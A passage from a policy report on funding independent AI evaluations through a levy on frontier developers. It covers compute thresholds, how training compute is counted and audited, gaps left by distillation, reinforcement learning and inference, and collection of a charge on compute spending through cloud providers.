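| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These are running totals, but a yearly levy on new training wouldn't charge again for models that were simply still on the market. A forecast based on a moving threshold, set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far, is more useful. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year above that threshold from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. This is close to the number of leading models that Erben and colleagues think regulators should concentrate on, which is 10 to 20.

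The forecast counts models, and most leading developers release several a year. If each had two or three above the moving threshold, 15 models would mean five to eight payers. The figure of two or three is a guess about release habits, which Kumar and Manning didn't forecast.

Their estimate could be wrong in either direction. The database they used includes only notable models, so it misses many of the smaller ones, but some of the models it includes may never go on sale in the EU or the United States. The growth rate, a median of 4.1 times a year, is a weighted average of two very different estimates, and the authors call the weighting subjective. The forecast also predates the past 18 months of releases. Bertuzzi's 2026 article says tens of models were expected to pass the EU line of 10^25 within months, but it doesn't give the number of developers.

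A lower threshold would raise little extra money and require auditing many more companies, some of them small. In Kumar and Manning's figures for 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute, and those in the next factor of ten used less than 9%. If all compute were charged at the same rate, the second group would contribute roughly $10 million of a $120 million budget.

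The moving line could exempt a developer because of a rival's decision. If A trained a model with 40 × 10^26 FLOP, the line would rise to 4 × 10^26, and D, at 3 × 10^26, would stop paying. The fund would also have to rely on one developer's declaration for the size of the largest run.

### Where the count can go wrong

Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can do per second. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues offer some support for this, reporting that a model trained at 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained with the same FLOP at 16. But if two developers rented identical chips for the same period, the one training at 8 bits could owe twice the levy of the one training at 16.

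In the extreme case, an emerging design called BitNet replaces most multiplications with much simpler steps. Erben and colleagues suggest, based on its energy use, that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would then count as 8 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. A levy should therefore define an operation broadly and avoid adjusting it for energy use. The New York and California laws go part of the way by counting integer as well as floating-point operations.

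Abandoned runs are harder to treat fairly. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues would leave out failed experiments, so a developer that trained three versions of a model with 10^26 FLOP each and released the best would pay for one. Charging for all three would remove the temptation to relabel costly training as research. But if a developer found dangerous behaviour halfway through a run and started again, it would also pay for the abandoned work, which would discourage it from restarting. A reasonable compromise is to trace the released model back through its saved versions and count every step that led to it. If a run crashed and restarted from a saved copy, the levy would cover the work up to that copy but not the work lost in the crash.

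Existing guidance conflicts on how to count compute when developers combine models. Suppose ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, become parts of one larger model. The Commission's rule adds their compute together, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest part, which gives 10^25 FLOP, though they concede that developers could use this to hide compute. The Commission's rule is therefore safer for a levy.

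Joint training raises the separate problem of who pays. If two companies each supply half the chips for a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and each has a free allowance of 10^26, neither owes anything on its share of 0.8 × 10^26. Adding up the compute of companies under common control wouldn't help if the partners were independent. The law could treat the training as a single run and make both partners liable for the whole charge.

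Developers could also easily avoid a levy limited to computing within a country's borders by training abroad, because they can rent chips almost anywhere. The AI Act takes a better approach by applying to developers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A levy could do the same and count all the compute used to train a model, although the auditor might then depend on records from a data centre it couldn't visit.

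A developer can also lower its levy by spreading a training run over two calendar years. Suppose the 3 × 10^26 FLOP run starts on 22 November and continues at a steady pace for 100 days. It uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year and 1.8 × 10^26 in the second. With a free allowance of 10^26 each year, the chargeable excess is 0.2 × 10^26 plus 0.8 × 10^26, or 10^26 in total. If the run finished within a single year, the excess would be 2 × 10^26 and the developer would pay twice as much. The law can close this gap by assigning a whole pre-training run to the year in which it ends. Later training of the same model would then count in the year it takes place, so that a developer selling a model for three years doesn't pay for its pre-training three times.

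### What an auditor would ask for

Outsiders can rarely check how much compute a developer used to train a model. When Epoch AI estimated the training compute of a 2020 OpenAI image model, it had a published figure for chip time but had to assume the number format and the utilisation. Erben and colleagues note that among companies building models specialised in reasoning, only the Chinese developer DeepSeek has shared detailed information about its training methods or compute use.

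Weak checking also lets one developer shift part of its levy onto the others. In the five-developer illustration, suppose A used the 30% margin to report 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 12 × 10^26. A cost-recovery levy would still have to raise $120 million, so A would save about $7.4 million and the other four would pay about 10% more. They would have a strong interest in an audit but no access to A's records.

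The auditor would need enough evidence to work through both methods independently:

- the number and type of chips, with the dates on which each group started and stopped;
- logs of utilisation for the whole run, and the number format used at each stage;
- the model's active parameters and the number of training tokens;
- the developer's own estimates, with its assumptions and margins of error;
- the history of saved versions that led to the released model;
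- a list of the chip time that the developer left out, with a reason for each exclusion.

The hardware total is the best place to start because it counts nearly all the work the chips did, including work the developer would prefer to exclude. The auditor can treat it as a ceiling and make the developer justify each deduction. The method can't measure each job when several share a chip, because utilisation logs don't separate them. It also misses computing that the developer bought through another company's model.

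The formula based on parameters and tokens then provides a cross-check. A gap well above the usual 1.4 times would need an explanation, such as an omitted stage of training or an unusual design. Cloud providers' records, including rental invoices, can independently confirm the chip time if the law lets the auditor obtain them.

The EU has a useful precedent for making developers produce records. The Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them for misleading answers. It first used the power on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That power covers compliance with the AI Act, so a levy would need a separate power.

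Even a thorough audit of declared training runs won't find runs that a developer has hidden. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers, keeping a register of big computing clusters, and protecting employees who report violations. They also suggest investigating any model that performs much better than expected from its declared compute. That last check is the cheapest, but it could produce false alarms, because better data or training methods could also explain the performance.

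## Allow for computing that a training charge misses

A developer can declare every training run honestly and still owe little for a very capable model. Reinforcement learning, distillation, better algorithms and longer inference can all make a model stronger while adding little to the compute of its main training run. An audit won't fix this, because the declared total may be correct.

### Reinforcement learning

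In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Generating the attempts uses much of the computing. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model generated about 2 trillion tokens at this stage.

The early gains from new reinforcement learning methods cost developers little. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until about September 2024, developers of most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. The new methods then let them cut pre-training about tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could instead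 spend $20 million and $2 million. A levy proportional to the total would fall by 89%. The tenfold figure is rough because it rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

This is Epoch AI's main explanation for why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model because using them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed. On the earlier trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A fund whose rate was based on that trend would have collected far too little that year.

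The gap narrows as reinforcement learning grows. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total, and the levy, by only 9%. Multiplying it by ten again raises them by another 82%. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning tenfold in about four months, between o1 and o3. R1's reinforcement learning cost about 20% as much as its pre-training.

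Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. He sees little sign that the extra 10^26 FLOP or so improved the model much. A levy that undercharged for the early gains, which needed little compute, would therefore have overcharged for this later training.

Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to reach the scale of the largest training runs by about 2026 and then to grow more slowly. A year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. If both forecasts are right, the drop in the base was temporary.

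A smaller gap would remain, because a charge per FLOP would collect less from reinforcement learning than from pre-training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, the charge would collect half as much from reinforcement learning as from pre-training on the same chips for the same time.

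### Distillation

In distillation, a developer puts questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce the answers. The student needs far less compute because the trial and error already took place in the teacher's training. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra partly on data from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and less than 0.01% as much for Phi-4-reasoning. Llama-Nemotron Ultra still scored about as well as R1 and o1 on benchmarks.

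The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, not its parameters, so even closed models can be distilled. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. This is one company's account of a competitor, and it doesn't establish how much the exchanges improved MiniMax's models.

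Denain and Wu's figures offer weak support for the idea that companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning from others which methods work. Final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on research computing and 9.6% of OpenAI's, which would fit if MiniMax had run fewer experiments. But the figure for Z.ai, another Chinese company behind the frontier, was only 12.3%. Denain and Wu call the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

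A levy would raise very little from the distillation itself. If each of 13 million exchanges contains 2,000 tokens and the student model has 200 billion active parameters, the usual formula puts training on the exchanges at 6 × 200 billion × 26 billion, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. At the previous section's illustrative price of $4 million per 10^26 FLOP, the developer would owe about $1,250.

### Better algorithms

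Better training methods can produce a stronger model from the same compute. OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on difficult mathematics and science questions. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to a new method rather than to much more training compute. Such advances also spread, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that any capability that appears at the frontier will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

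This means a fixed compute threshold will miss more models of a given capability over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year (an invented rate), a model that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP this year would take 10^26 next year and no longer exceed the New York threshold. The levy on it would fall from $12 million to nothing, though the model would be just as capable and would cost as much to test. The leading developers would probably use the savings to train a larger model and keep paying the levy, but the companies that followed them would no longer owe it.

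The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives could increase the amount of computing that a training charge misses. Officials would review the compute threshold at least every two years and take algorithmic efficiency into account, but they could only raise it. As algorithms become more efficient, a dangerous model takes less compute to train, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

A charge per FLOP can also fall most heavily on a developer whose model is not the best. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that, so Meta would have owed more for a model that did not clearly outperform its rivals' best.

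### More inference per answer

A finished model can do better on a hard question by working longer, for example by writing out more reasoning or trying several solutions. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases in inference.

His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like a model trained with 10^27. Each of the four tenfold increases in inference would therefore have to raise effective training compute by about 5.6 times. That rate is well within the range he cites, but the example assumes that the gains continue through all four increases. If each increase gave only a threefold gain, the total would be 81-fold instead of a thousandfold.

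Inference can also substitute for reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and o3 improved performance about as much as letting o1 use three times as many tokens.

Longer inference would raise the fund's token bill for evaluations without increasing what a training levy collects. Testers have to give the model as much inference as a determined user could buy, or they may miss what it can do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk.

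### Two similar models with very different bills

Suppose developer X trains a model from scratch. Developer Y trains a smaller base model, then distils X's model using the 13 million exchanges above, and reaches similar scores on the tests that evaluators use. The compute costs in the table are based on Epoch AI's figure of roughly $6 million for 3 × 10^24 FLOP, at $2 per chip-hour.

| Illustration | X, from scratch | Y, by distillation |
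|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Training on X's answers | None | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Cost of the compute | $600 million | $44 million |
| Levy at $4 million per 10^26 FLOP | $12 million | $0.88 million |
| Levy at $4.8 million per 10^26 FLOP, with the first 10^26 free | $9.6 million | $0 |

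X owes almost 14 times as much as Y under the single price, and Y owes nothing if the first 10^26 FLOP is free. If each model needs a major evaluation at the earlier illustrative cost of $2 million, Y's charge doesn't cover its own evaluation. Y's model might be weaker on tasks that the exchanges didn't cover, but the evaluators would have to test it to find out.

Distillation saves Y about $556 million in compute and only about $11 million in levy, so Y would choose it even without a levy. Penalties for avoidance would therefore do little to close this gap, and the law would have to change what counts toward the levy.

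### Counting all later training

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* adds the compute used for later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to that of the original run. The FRONTIER bill has nearly the same rule. The rule counts all of a developer's reinforcement learning and stops the developer from splitting one large run into a small original run and a large "update".

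If a developer builds five products on one base model, each product's computing total includes the base. That is tolerable for a threshold, but a levy on each total would charge for the same pre-training five times. The levy should charge for the base once and then for each addition.

The rule doesn't apply to Y, whose later training is already counted in its total. It could also miss a company that starts from someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine advises that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. Fine-tuning isn't on that list, but the act's definition seems to cover only a company that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company took a freely downloadable model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and added 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Training the resulting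 model would have taken 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but the company would probably owe nothing.

The European Commission's guidelines use a rule of thumb that a company modifying another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is instead one-third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

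That test covers a company that rebuilds much of a model, and it needn't double-count if the levy applies only to the added compute. But reinforcement learning can transform a model with less than one-third of the original compute. DeepSeek turned its base model into a rival to o1 with about 20% of the compute used to pre-train it. An outside company that had done the same work, and knew the original compute figure, would have stayed under the threshold.

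A company could also stay under the line by aiming for 30%, or two companies could each add 30% in turn, unless the rule added successive modifications together. The fallback also gives a modifier a reason to find a high estimate of the original model's training compute. If that model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the line is 10^26 for a modifier that knows the figure and 3.3 × 10^24 for one that doesn't. Distillation falls outside the test if the student has its own base model, because Y doesn't modify X's model.

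### Counting the teacher's computing

The Commission's rules require counting the compute used to generate training data, unless the data is public. If X's model has 2 trillion active parameters and uses two operations per parameter for each token, generating Y's 26 billion tokens of training data takes about 10^23 FLOP, which would raise Y's levy by only about $4,000.

The rule matters more when a company trains new models on the output of its own earlier ones. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1. A developer could repeat this process by letting a model work longer to produce better answers, training a new model to give those answers quickly, and starting again with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go this way, though Ord notes that no laboratory has yet shown the method working at that scale for language models. Each round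 uses a lot of inference, and counting it as training compute would bring it into the levy's base.

Counting the training of the teacher, X, which the Commission leaves out, would raise Y's bill from $0.88 million to $12.9 million. The levy would then charge for X's training run twice, once to X and once to Y, and twelve times if X had ten more students. Under a cost-recovery levy with only these two payers, X's share of the budget would fall from 93% to 48%. Y would also struggle to declare the right amount, since X has no reason to tell a competitor how much compute it used.

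Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model that generated its data. A levy can avoid the question by charging for the larger model once, in the year it is trained, even if the developer never releases it. This works better when one company owns both models.

New York's charge could miss such a teacher, because the act applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A developer could train and run the teacher elsewhere and offer only the student in New York. Under the European rule, a developer could publish the synthetic data, which would drop out of the count. It is also hard to prove that a student learned from a particular teacher. Denain and Wu mention tests in which Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because the model could have picked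 up the name from AI-written text on the web.

### New York's abandoned distillation clause

New York's first version of the law, the New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any student model distilled from one of those if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. An earlier New York State Senate print had no $5 million floor and would have treated even very cheap students as frontier models.

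The law measured compute cost by the final training run, at average US cloud prices. By Epoch AI's figures, $5 million buys about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, one-fortieth of the main threshold. Y's model, at $44 million, would have counted as a frontier model. But the duties would not have applied to Y, because they covered only "large developers" that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The clause would mainly have affected companies that had spent that much and were distilling their own models. A levy on both the distilled models and the models they were distilled from would often have charged the same company twice for related work.

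The definition also left several ways around it:

- It covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns to copy examples. A student could instead learn by reinforcement, with the teacher scoring its answers.
- The teacher had to be larger than the student, and outsiders rarely know the size of a closed model.
- The teacher had to meet the 10^26 test itself, so a developer could distil a model that was already a distillation.
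- A company that started from someone else's base model could argue that its final run covered only its own additions. Y's reinforcement learning would have cost about $4 million, which is below the floor.

The March 2026 amendment removed both the dollar test and the distillation clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The remaining definition is nearly identical to California's and depends only on compute.

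Restoring the clause would still leave an enforcement problem. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) argued in January that the state's attorney general had no practical way to make a foreign developer with no US presence comply. MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot are all Chinese companies, so a stricter clause could raise bills for American students while the largest known extraction went uncharged.

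### Charging all research computing

A levy on final training runs leaves out most of what developers spend on research computing. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute only about $500 million to the final runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI puts the projected total for 2025 at about $9 billion, so spending on research computing grew even as the final run shrank with GPT-5.

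A levy on all research computing would include the computing used for unreleased teacher models, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, without anyone having to trace which model benefited. It would replace the charge on final training runs, since charging both would count those runs twice. But it would also cover failed experiments and safety research, which there are good reasons to exempt.

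Widening the base to include experiments would make the distillation problem worse, because a company that learns from others runs fewer experiments and would therefore pay a smaller share of the levy. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs, but about 35 times as much on research computing as a whole. The spending periods differ by some months and the estimates are uncertain, but the difference is in the expected direction.

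A developer could then relabel research computing as computing for customers, which is easy when the same chips handle both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That total covers much more than research, so an auditor would have to separate out the research share. A charge on all compute spending would avoid that step but raise other problems, which the next section covers.

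### Metering inference

The most direct response to longer inference is to charge for it, but total inference mostly measures how popular a model is. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 2 trillion active parameters that writes a billion 500-token answers a day would use about 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, which is more than X used for training. At $4 million per 10^26 FLOP, the developer would owe about $29 million a year.

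Ord is concerned about the opposite case, in which someone scales up inference for a few important tasks, perhaps by 100,000 times. One such answer from the same model would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP and incur a levy of $8.

Metering would also double-count the answers that a developer generates for training, unless the law assigned them to one category. Developers could respond by licensing their models to other companies or by releasing the parameters, so that customers did the computing themselves. Ord points out that inference is easier to spread across many data centres than training is, which would make those customers hard to track.

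Ord suggests a less burdensome way to account for inference. A law could cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above a lower line, such as 10^24, if their later training prepares them to use a lot of inference. The law would then cover Y, because its base model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ord warns that a second tier would add complexity and blur the clear line that makes compute thresholds useful. Developers would also have a reason to argue that their later training served some other purpose.

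### Why compute still works as a first filter

Ord (2025) wrote in February, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, that inference scaling would "derail" governance by compute thresholds. By October he had softened this to "potentially undermine" and argued against abandoning the thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from longer inference, so the most capable models will probably still be among those with the largest training runs. Plateaus in inference scaling limit how far a small model can catch up.

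This argument justifies using training compute as a threshold well, but less well as a levy base, because an error too small to move a model across a threshold still changes the bill in proportion. Training compute can therefore determine which developers must register and open their records, while most of the charge is based on something else.

The filter would still need a way to add a model like Y's. Ord notes that the EU can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, while California's law doesn't allow this. New York's amended definition also depends on compute, and the state's AI office can only recommend changes to the act in the annual reports it must produce from 2028. A designated model would also need a different charge, because a rate per FLOP would still raise only $0.88 million from Y.

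## Consider a charge on compute spending, collected through cloud providers

A charge on compute spending would cover the experiments, synthetic data and unreleased teacher models that a charge on training runs misses, and nobody would have to count operations. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also records the bill, so it could collect the levy.

A levy on compute spending would still undercharge developers that use distillation. In the previous section's example, Y would pay less than a tenth as much as X for a model with similar scores.

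### Three definitions of spending

The narrowest definition of compute spending is the total of a developer's cloud invoices. A second is capital spending, the money a company puts into lasting assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. A third is the FRONTIER bill's "AI-related development expenditures", which the bill uses only as a size test.

The U.S. House of Representatives text defines these expenditures as amounts "paid or incurred" that are attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. It counts them regardless of accounting treatment, so a developer can't reduce the total by spreading the cost of its chips over several years. Salaries and purchased data seem to count, along with computing. The list doesn't include running a finished model for customers.

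The weak point is the word "attributable", because the definition gives no method for dividing the cost of a data centre that both trains models and serves customers. As with estimates of training compute, a rough figure may be accurate enough for a size test but not for calculating a levy.

The three measures can give very different results for the same work. Suppose developer P rents all its computing for $10 billion a year. Developer Q does the same amount of computing on its own chips and spends $24 billion this year on data centres. Both use 60% of their computing to develop models, and each spends another $3 billion on development staff and data.

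| Base (illustration) | P, which rents | Q, which owns |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | $10 billion | $0 |
| Capital spending | $0 | $24 billion |
| AI-related development expenditures | $9 billion | $17.4 billion |

The last figure for Q counts 60% of its construction spending as development and leaves out electricity. If Q built nothing the next year, its figure would fall to $3 billion plus running costs, while P's would stay at $9 billion. A fairer base for the charge would be the rental value of the computing each developer uses in a year, which is $10 billion for both.

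### What 0.05% of capital spending would raise

The most specific proposal for a charge on spending, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), suggests that leading AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start the fund with money from its founding members. The contributions would be an industry commitment, although a legislature could make the same formula compulsory.

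Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company. They compare this with the average audit fees of companies in the S&P 500 index. They also see an advantage in the fund growing automatically with AI development.

That growth has been much faster than any likely growth in the cost of testing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At 0.05%, the four would have paid $205 million in 2025 and would pay about $363 million in 2026. Even without contributions from other developers, the 2026 total would be three times the illustrative evaluation budget of $120 million.

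The average contribution would be about $91 million, nearly double the top of the range Koivula and Tlaie gave a year earlier. Amazon later raised its spending plan to about $220 billion, Fortune reported in July 2026. At that level, it would owe $110 million, almost the whole budget.

These totals overstate the proposed base, because the companies also buy warehouses, ordinary servers and AI chips that they rent to other businesses. If a third of the $725 billion counted as spending on general-purpose AI, the four would pay about $121 million, which matches the budget. If a fifth counted, they would pay $73 million. The proposal's own figures probably overstate the base too, since $100 billion was roughly the four companies' average spending on everything in 2025. The fund could therefore raise far too much or too little, depending on the share of spending that counts, which no company has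 to publish.

A cost-recovery levy would avoid the overshoot by lowering the rate each year, to about 0.017% if the whole $725 billion counted. It wouldn't correct who pays, because a developer that rents its computing has little capital spending and the charge would fall on its supplier. Little of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026 would count as its own capital spending, though some would enter the base as construction by its suppliers. Adding cloud invoices to the base would charge for the same chips twice, once when the supplier bought them and again when the developer rented them.

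### How a cloud provider would collect the levy

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers can act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks do in controlling money laundering. The paper is about keeping records, checking what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. Collecting a levy would use the same records and take five steps.

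**Identifying the customer.** The fund would give providers a list of the developers that owe the levy, including their affiliates. A provider would ask every customer with a large account whether it is on the list or buying for someone who is. Heim and colleagues think such checks are feasible because few customers rent computing on this scale. Providers already hold legal names, bank details and tax numbers. For the largest accounts, they could also investigate who ultimately owns the customer, as banks do with high-risk clients.

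The provider needs to tell apart types of computing job, such as training a model and answering users' requests, only if the law exempts some of them. The simplest evidence is the rental order, because a customer that wants tens of thousands of linked chips is probably training a large model. Power use and traffic between machines can provide further evidence. Training keeps the chips steadily busy and sends little data to the outside internet.

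Heim and colleagues cite software that sorted AI workloads by model design with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and a customer might disguise its work. They also worry that a 5% error rate is too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A levy can tolerate more error because the fund can refund an overcharge.

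Cloud providers could add the levy to developers' bills. If the five developers in the earlier illustrations use computing worth $100 billion a year, a budget of $120 million requires a rate of 0.12%. P's monthly invoice would average about $833 million, with a separate line for a levy of $1 million. Providers sometimes rent chips from one another, so the levy should apply only to the final sale to a listed developer. Otherwise it could be charged twice on the same chip-hour.

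The cloud provider would pass the levy to the fund within a fixed time, such as 30 days after the customer pays. The provider should owe the fund only what it has collected, and developers should stay liable for any levy they refuse to pay. If providers had to cover their customers' unpaid levies, they might demand large deposits from smaller developers.

The provider would report the sale to the fund, giving the customer's name, the amount billed, and the type and hours of chips supplied. The developer would receive the same statement and file its own annual return, which the fund would compare with the provider's report. The provider's report should leave out what the customer was running, partly because Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models themselves and rent computing to their competitors. If the law exempts some workloads, the developer should send its explanation straight to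 the fund so that the provider doesn't see it.

### Why a third party's report reduces evasion

A taxpayer can hide a transaction more easily when nobody else reports it. The best-known evidence is a field experiment on income tax in Denmark, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). It used a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who had filed tax returns. The authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

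The auditors found an evasion rate of well under 1% on income that employers, banks or other third parties had also reported to the authorities, and roughly 40% on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters made people declare more of the income that nobody else reported, but had no detectable effect on the rest, where there was little evasion to reduce. The difference in evasion between the two kinds of income is probably larger than these figures suggest, since audits don't find everything people hide.

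The Danish taxpayers were individuals, while the levy would apply to a few large companies with professional accountants and accounts that are published or audited for investors. Developers would probably cheat less without third-party reporting than the Danish figures imply, so such reporting would prevent less evasion. An employer also has little to gain from helping a worker understate a salary, whereas a cloud provider that owns part of a developer might be more willing to help it understate its compute spending.

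Exempting some workloads could let developers avoid part of the levy. The provider knows the invoice total but relies heavily on the developer to say how much went to training and how much to serving customers. If P used $6 billion of its $10 billion for development and declared only $4 billion, it would avoid a third of a levy that covered development alone. Applying the levy to the whole invoice would prevent this.

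The drawbacks of charging the whole invoice are that the levy would rise with a model's popularity and would also apply to computing for safety research. But a rate of 0.12% adds $1.20 to every $1,000 of computing, which is unlikely to discourage a safety test. At that rate, charging the whole invoice seems better than arguing over which computing to count. That could change if the budget grew tenfold while the spending subject to the levy did not.

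### Identification rules for cloud providers

The United States has no general rule that would make cloud providers identify the developers a levy covers. The nearest attempt was a January 2024 proposal by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), to report those customers' transactions that could result in the training of large AI models. The identity checks would also have covered foreign owners with at least 25% of a customer, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

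The proposal was still not in force as of a March 2025 copy, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. The bureau has since approached the problem through chip export controls. In January 2026 it changed its licensing policy for certain chips bound for China and Macau. Buyers must now screen their own customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote use, according to the Federal Register text.

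A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 1% of the 100,000 similar chips in the earlier training example.

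The US rule on remote access to advanced AI chips makes suppliers ask about a data centre's customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre won't or can't give enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation. A levy could similarly presume that a large customer is liable until it proves otherwise.

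None of this identifies an American developer renting chips in Virginia. Heim and colleagues recommend extending identification and record-keeping to domestic customers who use computing at frontier scale, which a levy law would have to do explicitly. WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the authority for all of its November rule, since a bill to give it power over remote access has not become law. A fund that relied on the bureau's powers would face the same dispute.

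### Developers that own their chips

Developers with their own data centres receive no invoice, so a levy on invoices alone would reward companies large enough to build. Heim and colleagues face the same problem in their oversight scheme and would not let a company escape by classing its computing as internal. A levy can close the gap with an imputed rent, the price that the owner would have paid to rent the same chips:

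**Imputed rent = number of chips × hours available × reference price per chip-hour**

If Q had 100,000 chips available all year (8,760 hours) at a reference price of $2 per chip-hour, its imputed rent would be $1.75 billion. At a rate of 0.12%, it would owe $2.1 million. Q could deduct the hours it rented to outside customers. If one of those customers were a liable developer, Q would collect the levy from it, as any other provider would.

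The fund could instead add up Q's own costs, but those depend on accounting choices. Suppose each chip, with its share of the building, costs $40,000 and lasts five years, and electricity and staff cost $2,000 a year per chip. The annual cost for 100,000 chips is $1 billion. If Q assumed the chips last eight years, the cost would fall to $700 million, and the levy would fall too.

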